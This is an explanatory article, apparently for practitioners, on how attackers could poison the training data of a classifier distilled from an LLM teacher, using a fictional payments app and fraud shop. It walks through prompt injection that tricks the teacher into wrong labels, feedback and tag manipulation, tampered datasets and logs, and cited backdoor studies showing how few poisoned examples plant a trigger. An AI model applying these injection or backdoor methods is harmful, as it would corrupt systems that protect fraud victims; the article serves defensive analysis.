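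SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a spam score based on how often the word appears in each kind of email:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of the legitimate emails that do. Take a set with 5,000 emails of each kind and a word that appears in ten legitimate emails and one spam email. Its score is 0.09, which counts in favour of an email. If an attacker sends 100 spam emails containing the word, its score rises to 0.91, and the word now counts heavily against any email that includes it. A common word, found in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. (SpamBayes smooths these scores before combining them into a verdict on the whole email.)

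Nelson and colleagues' broadest attack filled each attack email with the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of newsgroup posts. When these emails made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But the emails were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails combined. The payments app could block this version of the attack by limiting message length.

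A second attack needed far less text because it was meant to block one specific email, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of the words the email would contain and sent spam that included them. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

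The owners of the fake shop could try something similar by sending the payments app harmless questions about delivery that mention the shop's name. The teacher would correctly label them "other", so the name would appear in the student's training data mostly with that label. When a victim later reported the shop, the name would make the student less likely to choose the correct label. Nelson and colleagues' percentages do not apply to a model like BERT, which processes words in context instead of scoring each one separately. The attacker still needs no more access than a customer has.

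### Messages that fool the teacher

An attacker who controls only the text can still influence the label by getting the teacher to make a mistake. The attacker can describe a fraud as though it were a quarrel about a late parcel, or use *prompt injection*, which means hiding an instruction in the text to be classified. A prompted classifier receives the company's instructions and the customer's message as a single piece of text. Because it is trained to follow instructions, it may follow one hidden in the customer's message.

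*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on seven tasks by hiding an instruction to output the word "HACKED" at the beginning, middle or end of the input. The most effective injection for each position worked on 89 to 100% of film reviews the model was meant to sort by sentiment, and on 84 to 89% of comments it was meant to check for toxicity.

Later models follow such instructions less often, though the tests differ too much to show a clear trend. *PromptShield* (2025) used 200 queries with a similar injected instruction, which GPT-4o followed in 43% of cases and GPT-4o-mini, the teacher in DSPy's tutorial, in 58%. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. A language model judged that 19.6% of the attacks succeeded on average, but the rate ranged from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview.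 A team labelling thousands of messages may well choose a small, cheap model as its teacher, so the average could be a poor estimate of its risk.

These figures don't measure how often an injection produces a wrong label. "HACKED" is not on any classifier's list of labels, so a simple filter would remove it from the payments app's log. An attacker would instead ask for "other", which is a valid answer and passes the filter. Piet and colleagues point out that checking an output's format cannot catch a wrong answer in the right format.

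### A student that ignores instructions

Replacing the prompted classifier with a trained one can remove much of this danger from live use. Piet and colleagues designed Jatmo for that purpose. They reasoned that a model learns to follow instructions during *instruction tuning*, the training stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A base model trained on only one task, without instruction tuning, should therefore treat an instruction in its input as more text to process.

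The method has three steps. The team collects inputs $D_i$ for the task, which might be film reviews. The teacher $M$ receives each input together with the task prompt $P$ and produces an output:

$$R_i = M(P + D_i)$$

The team then fine-tunes the base model on the pairs $(D_i, R_i)$, which leave out the prompt $P$, so the finished model $F$ receives only the input and computes $F(D)$. The payments app does much the same when it removes the instructions from its log and trains on messages and labels.

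For each task, Piet and colleagues trained a student from davinci-002, an OpenAI model without instruction tuning, using 400 examples and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher. Each student's quality was within 2% of the teacher's. They attacked the models with ten injections from a public hacking competition and three written by hand for each task, placing each injection in three positions in every test input. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the students. No attack on a student succeeded on the three tasks that resemble classification (sentiment, toxicity and sentence similarity).

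An attack counted as a success only if the output contained "HACKED" and nothing else. Piet and colleagues checked one task, news summaries, by hand and found four partial successes among 3,900 injections, so this strict test probably missed few partial successes. They tested only kinds of injection known at the time. They also warn that Jatmo is not designed to stop *adversarial examples*, which contain no instructions but are worded so that a model misreads them. For example, a fraudster who describes a theft as a delivery problem could still mislead the student.

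In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) attacked Jatmo-style students with more varied injections, produced by adapting HouYi, an automated attack tool. They trained three open models to summarise reviews of beauty products, using 1,500 summaries by GPT-3.5. They then tested each model on 72 injections with an instruction to add a word to the end of its summary and 72 with a request for the current date.

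| Model after fine-tuning | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.7% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% |

Injections that mixed languages or mentioned computer code succeeded more often. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn some instruction-following from web pages in their pretraining data, such as tutorials. Their reported success rates are higher than Piet and colleagues' partly because they counted an attack as successful when the model wrote a summary and then added the word. They also report that models that wrote better summaries were easier to attack, but three student models and one much larger baseline are too few to establish that.

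The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo matters most to a team choosing a student model. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and fine-tuning it on one task gave it no protection in this test. Piet and colleagues had predicted this and urged companies to keep offering base models for fine-tuning. A BERT-style classifier is even safer against this kind of attack because it can't write an extra word or a date.

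### When an injection becomes a training label

Jatmo protects the student after training, but the teacher can still follow an injected instruction while labelling the data. Piet and colleagues call their labelling step safe only because they use the teacher on harmless inputs, "never on any attacker-controlled input". The payments app cannot meet that condition, because its log contains messages from anyone who chose to write.

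Security surveys usually assign data poisoning and prompt injection to different stages. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) places poisoning mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning, and injection in deployment. In a pipeline that trains a student model on the teacher's logged answers, the teacher's deployment also produces the student's training data. A successful injection sends one message to the wrong desk, and the same wrong answer may later become a training label.

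The number of wrong labels depends on how often the teacher follows the injection. Suppose the attackers' 400 messages all describe frauds and contain an instruction to answer "other", and the teacher obeys a fraction $q$ of them. The expected number of wrongly labelled examples in the training set is:

$$q\,n\,\frac{K}{N} = 100\,q$$

At $q = 0.2$, near the average in INFUSE, 20 planted examples would have the label "other" and the remaining 80 would correctly have "fraud report". The attack might then backfire, because the student would be trained mostly on correct labels for this style of message. At $q = 0.9$, 90 would have the label "other" and only 10 would have "fraud report". Attackers therefore have good reason to test different wordings on the live app first, and they could infer the label from how quickly the fraud desk replies.

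The instruction could affect a student trained on these examples even if the student doesn't follow it. The same wording would appear beside "other" many times in the training data, so the student could learn it as a trigger, as it might with any repeated phrase. Neither Piet and colleagues nor Suri and McCrae measured this effect, because both studies tested students whose training labels came from clean inputs. But fraud victims would not use that wording in their reports, so the fake shop's owners would still need the student to associate "other" with the shop's name.

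Protecting the teacher is a separate problem from protecting the student, and some members of the Jatmo team have since worked on it. *StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, proposes *structured queries*, which keep the prompt and the data apart in a general-purpose model. A company that rents its teacher from a provider cannot make that change itself.

### Ratings and corrections

Many apps ask users whether an answer was right. The payments app might ask customers, "Did your message reach the right team?" and let them choose the correct one. If that choice replaces the teacher's label in the log, attackers control both the text and the label of their own messages. They no longer need the teacher to mislabel a message, and all 100 of their sampled examples could have the wrong label.

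A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives the user less power, because the model still writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with only these votes could teach a model something false. The imagined attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the answer if it is false and rejects it if it is true. Even a strong model will often give the false answer to such a request, as GPT-5 did in 43% of 150 attempts.

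Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rather than attacking a live service. They trained the model on 2,000 examples, of which 200 imitated the attacker's ratings and the rest were ordinary feedback data. The training method, KTO, makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They then asked the model, without the attacker's instructions, to choose between the true statements and the false ones, which included the claim that an invented animal called a "wag" existed.

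| Training data | False statement chosen |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| Ratings on random choices | 51% |
| The same, with the target question added to each prompt | 65% |
| False answers inserted directly | 97% |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so the test would have given the team no warning. The last row represents an attacker with write access to the data. The gap between 65% and 97% roughly indicates how much an attacker gains by writing the answer instead of rating it.

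The attack was much less reliable when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the fake financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its free answers contained the false content. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers with the original 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because the model could already write it. DPO, a different training method, produced an effect of only 11% in the two-choice test, though Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' results as comparable.

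The two-choice results are more relevant to a classifier, which always picks from a fixed list. However, the payments app would probably use ratings as a filter rather than use KTO, training only on messages whose answers customers approved. Attackers could then use their ratings to make a weak injection more effective. If the injection works on the teacher for 80 of their 400 messages, they approve those 80 answers and leave the rest unrated. Suppose honest customers approve the answers to one message in ten, or 1,960 of their 19,600. The approved messages then number 2,040, and 3.9% of them are the attackers' fraud reports, mislabelled "other". Without the filter, those 80 messages would be only 0.4% of the log.

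### Tags and other selection rules

When a team filters its log by tags, as Bedrock allows, anyone who can influence the tags can influence which entries are selected. AWS allows up to 16 tags on a request, with names such as "priority" and "intent". The tags are trustworthy if the code sets them from facts the company knows, such as which desk received the message, but less so if it copies something the customer chose.

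Suppose the payments app asks customers to pick a topic from a menu and stores the answer as a tag. In one month, 5,000 of the 20,000 messages have the tag "payment problem", and the company trains on only those. If the attackers chose that topic for all 400 of their messages, all 400 enter the training set and make up 8% of it. That is four times their share under random sampling, and the attackers didn't have to send any extra messages. Rules that favour difficult messages have the same weakness. Attackers can deliberately write ambiguous messages, which a service like Pioneer would then select for training.

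Attackers can also do harm by keeping examples out of the training set. If 12 of the fraud reports in the log concern the fake shop, an employee could exclude all 12 by retagging them as staff tests. A reviewer would then find no false text or label in the training set. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all research on poisoning is about inserting or replacing content, and they call poisoning by deletion "an understudied area". The student might still classify later reports about the shop correctly, because it would learn from other fraud reports. An outsider would need an insider's help or a stolen account to exclude reports, unless the app lets customers delete or withdraw their messages.

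### Annotators and outside datasets

A company that does not trust its teacher's labels may hire people to check or replace them. This prevents prompt injection during labelling, because a person will not obey an instruction in a customer's message, but it gives each annotator direct control over labels. If five annotators divide the 5,000 messages equally, each receives about 50 of the 250 fraud reports. An annotator who marks all 50 as "other" mislabels only 1% of the training set but removes a fifth of the fraud reports from their class. A bribed annotator could mislabel only the reports that mention one shop. If nobody else labelled the same messages, the company could not easily tell this from carelessness.

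An attacker who publishes a dataset controls every text and label in it, and doesn't need to contact the target company. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, which anyone can use. An attacker could upload an altered copy of a well-known dataset, or a new one with a description that fits a common task. The attacker still needs somebody to choose the dataset. Even Prompt2Model, which searches Hugging Face automatically, leaves that decision to the user. The user can see from the description whether a dataset is about banking, but would have to read the rows to notice that some labels are wrong.

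As with planted messages, the number of poisoned examples can be small. If the payments app added 3,000 rows from a public banking dataset to its own 5,000 examples, and an attacker had altered 80 of the added rows, 1% of the training set would be poisoned. The public libraries that host such datasets also supply base models, so an attacker could offer a tampered model instead of tampered examples.

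### Write access to the log store

Someone who can write to the log store controls all three parts of an example, because they can invent messages, change labels and delete records. An attacker who can edit the final training file also avoids losing poisoned examples to sampling. They can poison 100 examples by editing 100 records, whereas a customer would have to send 400 messages. An outsider could get this access through a stolen password or a storage area with the wrong permissions.

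The attacker's influence depends on how the team uses the log. If the team uses the logged responses as labels, a forged response goes straight into training, but it has no effect if the teacher answers the prompts again. Invented messages would stay in the training data either way. Each stored prompt contains the company's instructions as well as the customer's message, so an attacker who edited the definition of a fraud report there could make an uncompromised teacher produce the wrong labels. The team could prevent this by extracting the customers' messages and adding a fresh copy of the instructions before relabelling.

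### Each retraining is another opportunity

A company that trains its classifier once gives attackers one chance, and they may not know when it is. Automatic retraining gives them a new chance every month. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of success, independent of the others, the probability of at least one success in $m$ attempts would be:

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.1$ and monthly retraining, the chance of at least one success in a year is 72%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers can learn from failure and the company may notice what they are doing. A regular schedule mostly helps the attackers, who can send a message after each update to see whether the label has changed.

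How long planted messages stay in the training set depends on which data the company keeps. Suppose it adds 5,000 sampled messages every month and never removes any. Attackers who send 400 messages every month, of which 100 are sampled, keep a 2% share, or 1,200 of 60,000 examples after a year. If they send 400 messages only once, their share falls to 0.17% by the end of the year, but their 100 examples are still there. Those examples may still matter, because Hillel and colleagues found in tests with fake news that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share.

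Training only on the latest month's log would remove the planted messages sooner, but might not remove their effect. Once the student replaces the teacher in the app, the log will contain the student's own answers. If the planted messages have trained it to label reports about the fake shop "other", next month's log will contain real victims' reports with that label. The company would then train the next version on them, and the error could continue after the attackers had stopped sending messages. The student would probably also assign these labels with high confidence, so reviewing only uncertain cases would miss them. Relabelling each month's messages with the original teacher, or having staff correct a sample, would keep the error from carrying over to the next version, provided that the teacher and the staff label such reports correctly.

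Retraining only on the classifier's mistakes is not a complete defense either. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker might design emails that the current filter misclassifies, which would put them in the training set.

### Attacks on real services

The clearest public evidence of real attacks concerns feedback on email. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google researcher, describes advanced groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Because they both wrote the spam and reported it, the spammers controlled the text and the label. Bursztein calls these "attempts" and does not report that any of them changed the filter's behaviour. But the attackers found the method worth repeating, even against Gmail's enormous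 volume of honest feedback. The payments app, with 20,000 messages a month, would take much less effort to attack.

Bursztein also describes people using feedback to attack legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein does not say that anybody trained a classifier on these ratings, but a company that trained on such ratings would be exposed to the same kind of campaign.

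Attackers submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a real case of poisoning through a service's ordinary submission route. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes training-data poisoning as far more dangerous to the company's DeepQuarantine spam model than inputs designed to fool the finished model. One reason is that DeepQuarantine is only one part of a larger system, so attackers cannot interact with it directly.

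For the other routes, the evidence comes from experiments or from the way the tools work. Nelson and colleagues ran their attacks on a public collection of emails, and Hillel and colleagues simulated their users' feedback. Prompt injection is easy to demonstrate against prompted models, but the claim that a fooled teacher produces a poisoned student rests on how log-based training works, not on a test of the whole chain. The same is true of the claims about customer-chosen tags, bribed annotators, altered public datasets and edited logs. The shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that these routes are unused, because few companies would have reason to publicise such an attack, and one aimed at a single shop would barely change the classifier's overall accuracy.

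## What poisoned examples do to a classifier, and how many are needed

If the people behind the fake shop send 400 messages in a month, about 100 of them end up among the payments app's 5,000 training examples. Whether so few planted messages can change the classifier depends largely on whether they share a feature that the honest ones lack.

### How a model learns a rare trigger

The training loss is an average over all the examples, so it splits into an average over the honest ones and an average over the poisoned ones. With $k$ poisoned examples among $N$:

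$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta), \qquad \rho = \frac{k}{N}$$

For the payments app, $\rho$ is 0.02, so the honest messages have 49 times the weight of the planted ones. Where the two terms conflict, the honest messages usually determine the prediction. Suppose all 100 planted messages read like ordinary fraud reports but are labeled "other", while 245 honest fraud reports are labeled correctly. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, the loss is lowest when the model gives "other" a probability of 100/345, or 29%. The model still labels such messages "fraud report", but with less confidence.

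A trigger removes the conflict. Take a simplified classifier whose score for "other", minus its score for "fraud report", is:

$$s(x) = g(x) + v\,t(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ depends on the ordinary wording of the message, $t(x)$ is 1 if the message contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and $v$ is a weight that training adjusts. For the message about the missing £240, $g(x)$ is −3.3, which gives "other" a probability of about 0.04. If an attacker plants a copy with the trigger and the label "other", its loss starts at 3.3. Raising $v$ from 0 to 6 increases the copy's score to 2.7 and the probability of "other" to 0.94, which reduces the loss to 0.07. Messages without the trigger have $t(x) = 0$, so their scores don't change, and neither does clean accuracy.

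The fake shop's name can work as a trigger even if some honest messages contain it, because the attackers wrote nearly all of the examples that mention the shop, even though they wrote only 2% of the training set. If the shop is mentioned in all 100 planted messages and in three fraud reports from real victims, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives "other" a probability of 100/103, or 97%, for messages with that name.

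The simplified classifier also suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share. Suppose the training software makes one pass through the data in batches of $B$ examples, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of each change. The weight $v$ then rises by:

$$\Delta v = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

The symbol $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the planted label when training reaches the $i$-th poisoned example. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula because additional honest messages add updates that do not move $v$. In a real language model, the same weights serve many features, so honest text can disturb what the model has learned about a trigger, to a degree that only experiments can determine.

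### 250 documents in pretraining

The most detailed experiments used models that generate text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included planted documents. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They ran each set-up three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, for a total of 72 models.

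The planted behaviour was crude, in that a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

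The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the training text to succeed, the largest model would have required more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

In an experiment that took less compute, Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. Each poisoned example had less effect when a batch contained more of them, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

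### The same test in fine-tuning

Teams usually build a trained classifier by fine-tuning an existing model, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the payments app. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The training data combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and poisoned examples, in which harmful requests with the trigger were followed by compliant answers. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

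They also measured *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally. A low value would mean the backdoor goes off by accident, which makes it easier to notice. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high across these experiments. One model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused every harmful request that had no trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

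Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service produced the same pattern, though the attack needed more poisoned examples than with Llama. Souly and colleagues could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method. In a second test on GPT-3.5-turbo, they planted the switch from English to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set, and 90 are 0.09% of the largest.

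The training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The formula for $\Delta v$ also predicts that a higher learning rate reduces this number, though in real models it did not fall in exact proportion.

Souly and colleagues then searched for an equation that would fit their results. For the German test on GPT-3.5-turbo, they found:

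$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

In this equation, $n$ is the total number of training examples and $k$ is the number of poisoned ones. Solving it for 80% success gives about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when $n$ is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than those found in the experiments, perhaps because the 0.9 is rounded. The ratio between them does not depend on that rounding, and it implies that a training set 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data about as well, so this one is unreliable for predicting results for much larger or smaller sets.

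These experiments tested whether a model complied with requests, changed language or wrote gibberish, and none tested classification. The figure of 250 is particularly hard to apply to a classifier because it refers to long documents used to pretrain a model from scratch. The fine-tuning results are a better guide. The payments app's 5,000 examples fall within the range that Souly and colleagues tested, and the simplified classifier shows how a rare feature can affect a label much as it affects a longer answer. The number of poisoned examples needed could still be quite different. A classifier with two labels has less to learn than a model that has to answer in German, so fewer examples might be enough. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so a compact model like BERT might need more.

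### Evidence from classifiers

Souly and colleagues cite two earlier studies that planted triggers in models, so that a fixed phrase in the input changed their behaviour in both classification and text generation. These are *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, by Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021), and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, by Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023). Wan's team attacked T5, an older language model, and could make it treat almost any word or phrase they chose as negative with as few as 100 poisoned examples. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan's team did not examine how the result changed with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

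A more recent experiment resembles the payments app more closely. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagined a security team that uses a language model to decide which alerts to investigate. Each alert contained a user's name, a description of a suspicious process and a label, "malicious" or "benign". The clean dataset had 850 benign alerts and 150 malicious ones. They poisoned it by adding about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled "benign", which made up 9% of the enlarged dataset. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B to choose between the two labels.

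| Model | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts labelled "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models missed every malicious alert from Alice. Karlsen and Eilertsen stress that the poisoned models still scored far better than the same models before fine-tuning, so a team that made only that comparison would probably adopt them. The poisoned Llama model was 13 points less accurate than one fine-tuned on clean data, which would have raised suspicion, but for Qwen the difference was only about 3 points. The clean Qwen model also missed 71% of Alice's alerts, so poisoning accounts for only the remaining 29 points.

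The results do not prove that the models learned anything specific to Alice. Because 85% of the clean alerts were benign, a classifier that labelled everything "benign" would score about 85%, slightly above both poisoned models. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% and the untrained Qwen scored 17.3%, which add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if the untrained model labelled every alert "malicious" and the poisoned models labelled every alert "benign" on the same test set. Karlsen and Eilertsen could have ruled this out by reporting how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught. If the models missed those too, the attack damaged them generally instead of creating a blind spot for one user. The alerts were also synthetic and nearly identical in structure, which makes any pattern in them easier to learn.

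Accuracy is a poor warning sign when the attacked class is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of classifiers that identify vehicles from sound, reports an attack that changed 48 training labels from "truck" to "car". These were 0.5% of the labels. The resulting model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. If a fraction $\beta$ of the examples belongs to the attacked class, even the complete failure of that class can reduce accuracy by no more than:

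$$\Delta\text{Acc}_{\max} \le \beta$$

Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. In the payments app, missing only the 12 reports about the fake shop among a month's 20,000 messages would lower a classifier's accuracy by 0.06 points.

The attack on the trucks had no trigger and changed only about one in six truck labels. The earlier calculation for messages that look alike would not predict such a large effect from so few labels. The truck recordings may already have been hard to distinguish from cars, so that changing a few labels was enough. If so, the result would be a poor guide to classes that are easy to tell apart, but it may still be relevant to fraud reports and ordinary complaints, which can also be very similar.

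Poisoning can cause false alarms as well as missed cases. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning at most 1% of 6,000 training examples could make a text classifier raise false alarms on almost all ordinary texts of chosen kinds.

### Poisoning only the labels

The attacks above on Alice's alerts work because the attacker chooses texts with a common feature. An annotator or a teacher model cannot choose the texts, because the company supplies them and gets back only labels. They can still cause errors, even without an elaborate method, on texts that share an existing feature, such as the fake shop's name.

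Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that label changes alone can also teach a model to react to a trigger that appears in none of its training examples. They tested their method, FLIP, on image classifiers, mainly with CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For example, the attacker might want the trained model to classify any truck with a faint wave pattern (the trigger) over it as a deer.

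FLIP has three stages. The attacker first trains a private model on conventionally poisoned data, in which the images do contain the trigger, and saves the model's weights at many points during training. The second stage is a search for labels that would push a model in the same direction when it trains on clean images. Starting from the private model's weights $\theta_j$, the attacker compares one training step on the poisoned images, which leads to $\theta_{j+1}$, with one step on clean images and candidate labels, which leads to $\phi_{j+1}$. The search minimises the distance between the two results:

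$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{j+1}-\phi_{j+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{j+1}-\theta_j\rVert^2}$$

The candidate labels are sets of probabilities, which an annotator could not submit, so in the last stage the attacker picks the images for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class and relabels them as that class. The victim then trains normally on unaltered images, some of which have false labels.

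The table gives Jha and colleagues' results for one type of image model and three triggers. The clean accuracy is for the wave pattern.

| Labels changed | Clean accuracy | Success, wave pattern | Success, corner patches | Success, three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
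| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The trigger matters at least as much as the number of changed labels. Three hundred changes were almost enough for the corner patches, while 1,500 achieved little with the three pixels. The type of model matters too. With the wave pattern and 1,500 changes, the attack's success rate fell to 82.4% on a second model design and 69.5% on a third.

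*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated part of the experiment. With 3% of the labels changed, the wave pattern succeeded 99.7% of the time, averaged over three runs, which confirms the main result. The patch trigger, tested in a single run, reached only 32.4%, against the published 99.9%. Dey and Islam describe a nine-pixel patch in one corner, whereas Jha and colleagues put a patch in every corner, so the triggers may have differed.

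FLIP also depends on what the attacker knows. The search works best when the attacker knows the training images, and it becomes weaker as that knowledge shrinks. Knowing the design of the victim's model matters less, but the attack is still weaker when the attacker plans it on a very different model. When Jha and colleagues designed labels for a small model and then used them to fine-tune the last layer of a large pretrained one, 1,500 changed labels gave a success rate of 40%. The payments app would also fine-tune a pretrained model.

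A teacher model is in a better position than an annotator to carry out such an attack, because the company sends it every text and may train on its full set of probabilities. Jha and colleagues' version for this case, softFLIP, keeps the probabilities from the second stage and is more effective than changing labels outright. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher barely passed to its student. In their test, the teacher reacted to the trigger 99.9% of the time and the student 0.2% of the time. The student's training images did not contain the trigger, so the teacher's planted behaviour never affected the labels. The payments app might not have this protection, because outsiders write its training texts and could include the trigger.

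All of this evidence comes from images and may not transfer to text. A faint wave pattern overlaps with the lines and textures of ordinary pictures, so false labels on those pictures might teach the classifier to respond to the pattern. However, Jha and colleagues found that changing the labels of the images most similar to the trigger worked no better than choosing images at random, so FLIP must depend on subtler patterns. A rare word, by contrast, is either in a message or not. If no training text contained the word, $t(x)$ would be 0 for all of them in the simplified classifier, and no choice of labels could change $v$. A real language model might connect the word with similar ones, but that would need testing.

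### When the share matters as well

Other studies of fine-tuning support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the thresholds they report differ. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 and models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour in a model that uses software tools, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. In four runs that differed only in their random starting point, the backdoor's success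 rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the training method, so a count from one study cannot serve as a safety limit in another. Souly and colleagues provide the stronger evidence that adding clean data hardly weakens the attack, because they varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, while Pallakonda and colleagues varied it only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

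There is less evidence for text classifiers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) always trains its sentiment classifier on 10,000 examples, so doubling the share of poisoned examples also doubles their count. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses 3,000 clean and 300 poisoned examples for sorting news stories and for another classification task. Neither design can separate the effect of the count from that of the share. An experiment could do so by training the same classifier with, say, 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean ones.

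The share of poisoned examples had a clearer effect on how selective the backdoor was. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models showed the planted behaviour on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models were that selective, so clean data helped the attacker keep the backdoor hidden.

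Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean examples made the attack stronger. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, plus 500 poisoned images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The model then classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%, even though the poisoned share of the training set had fallen.

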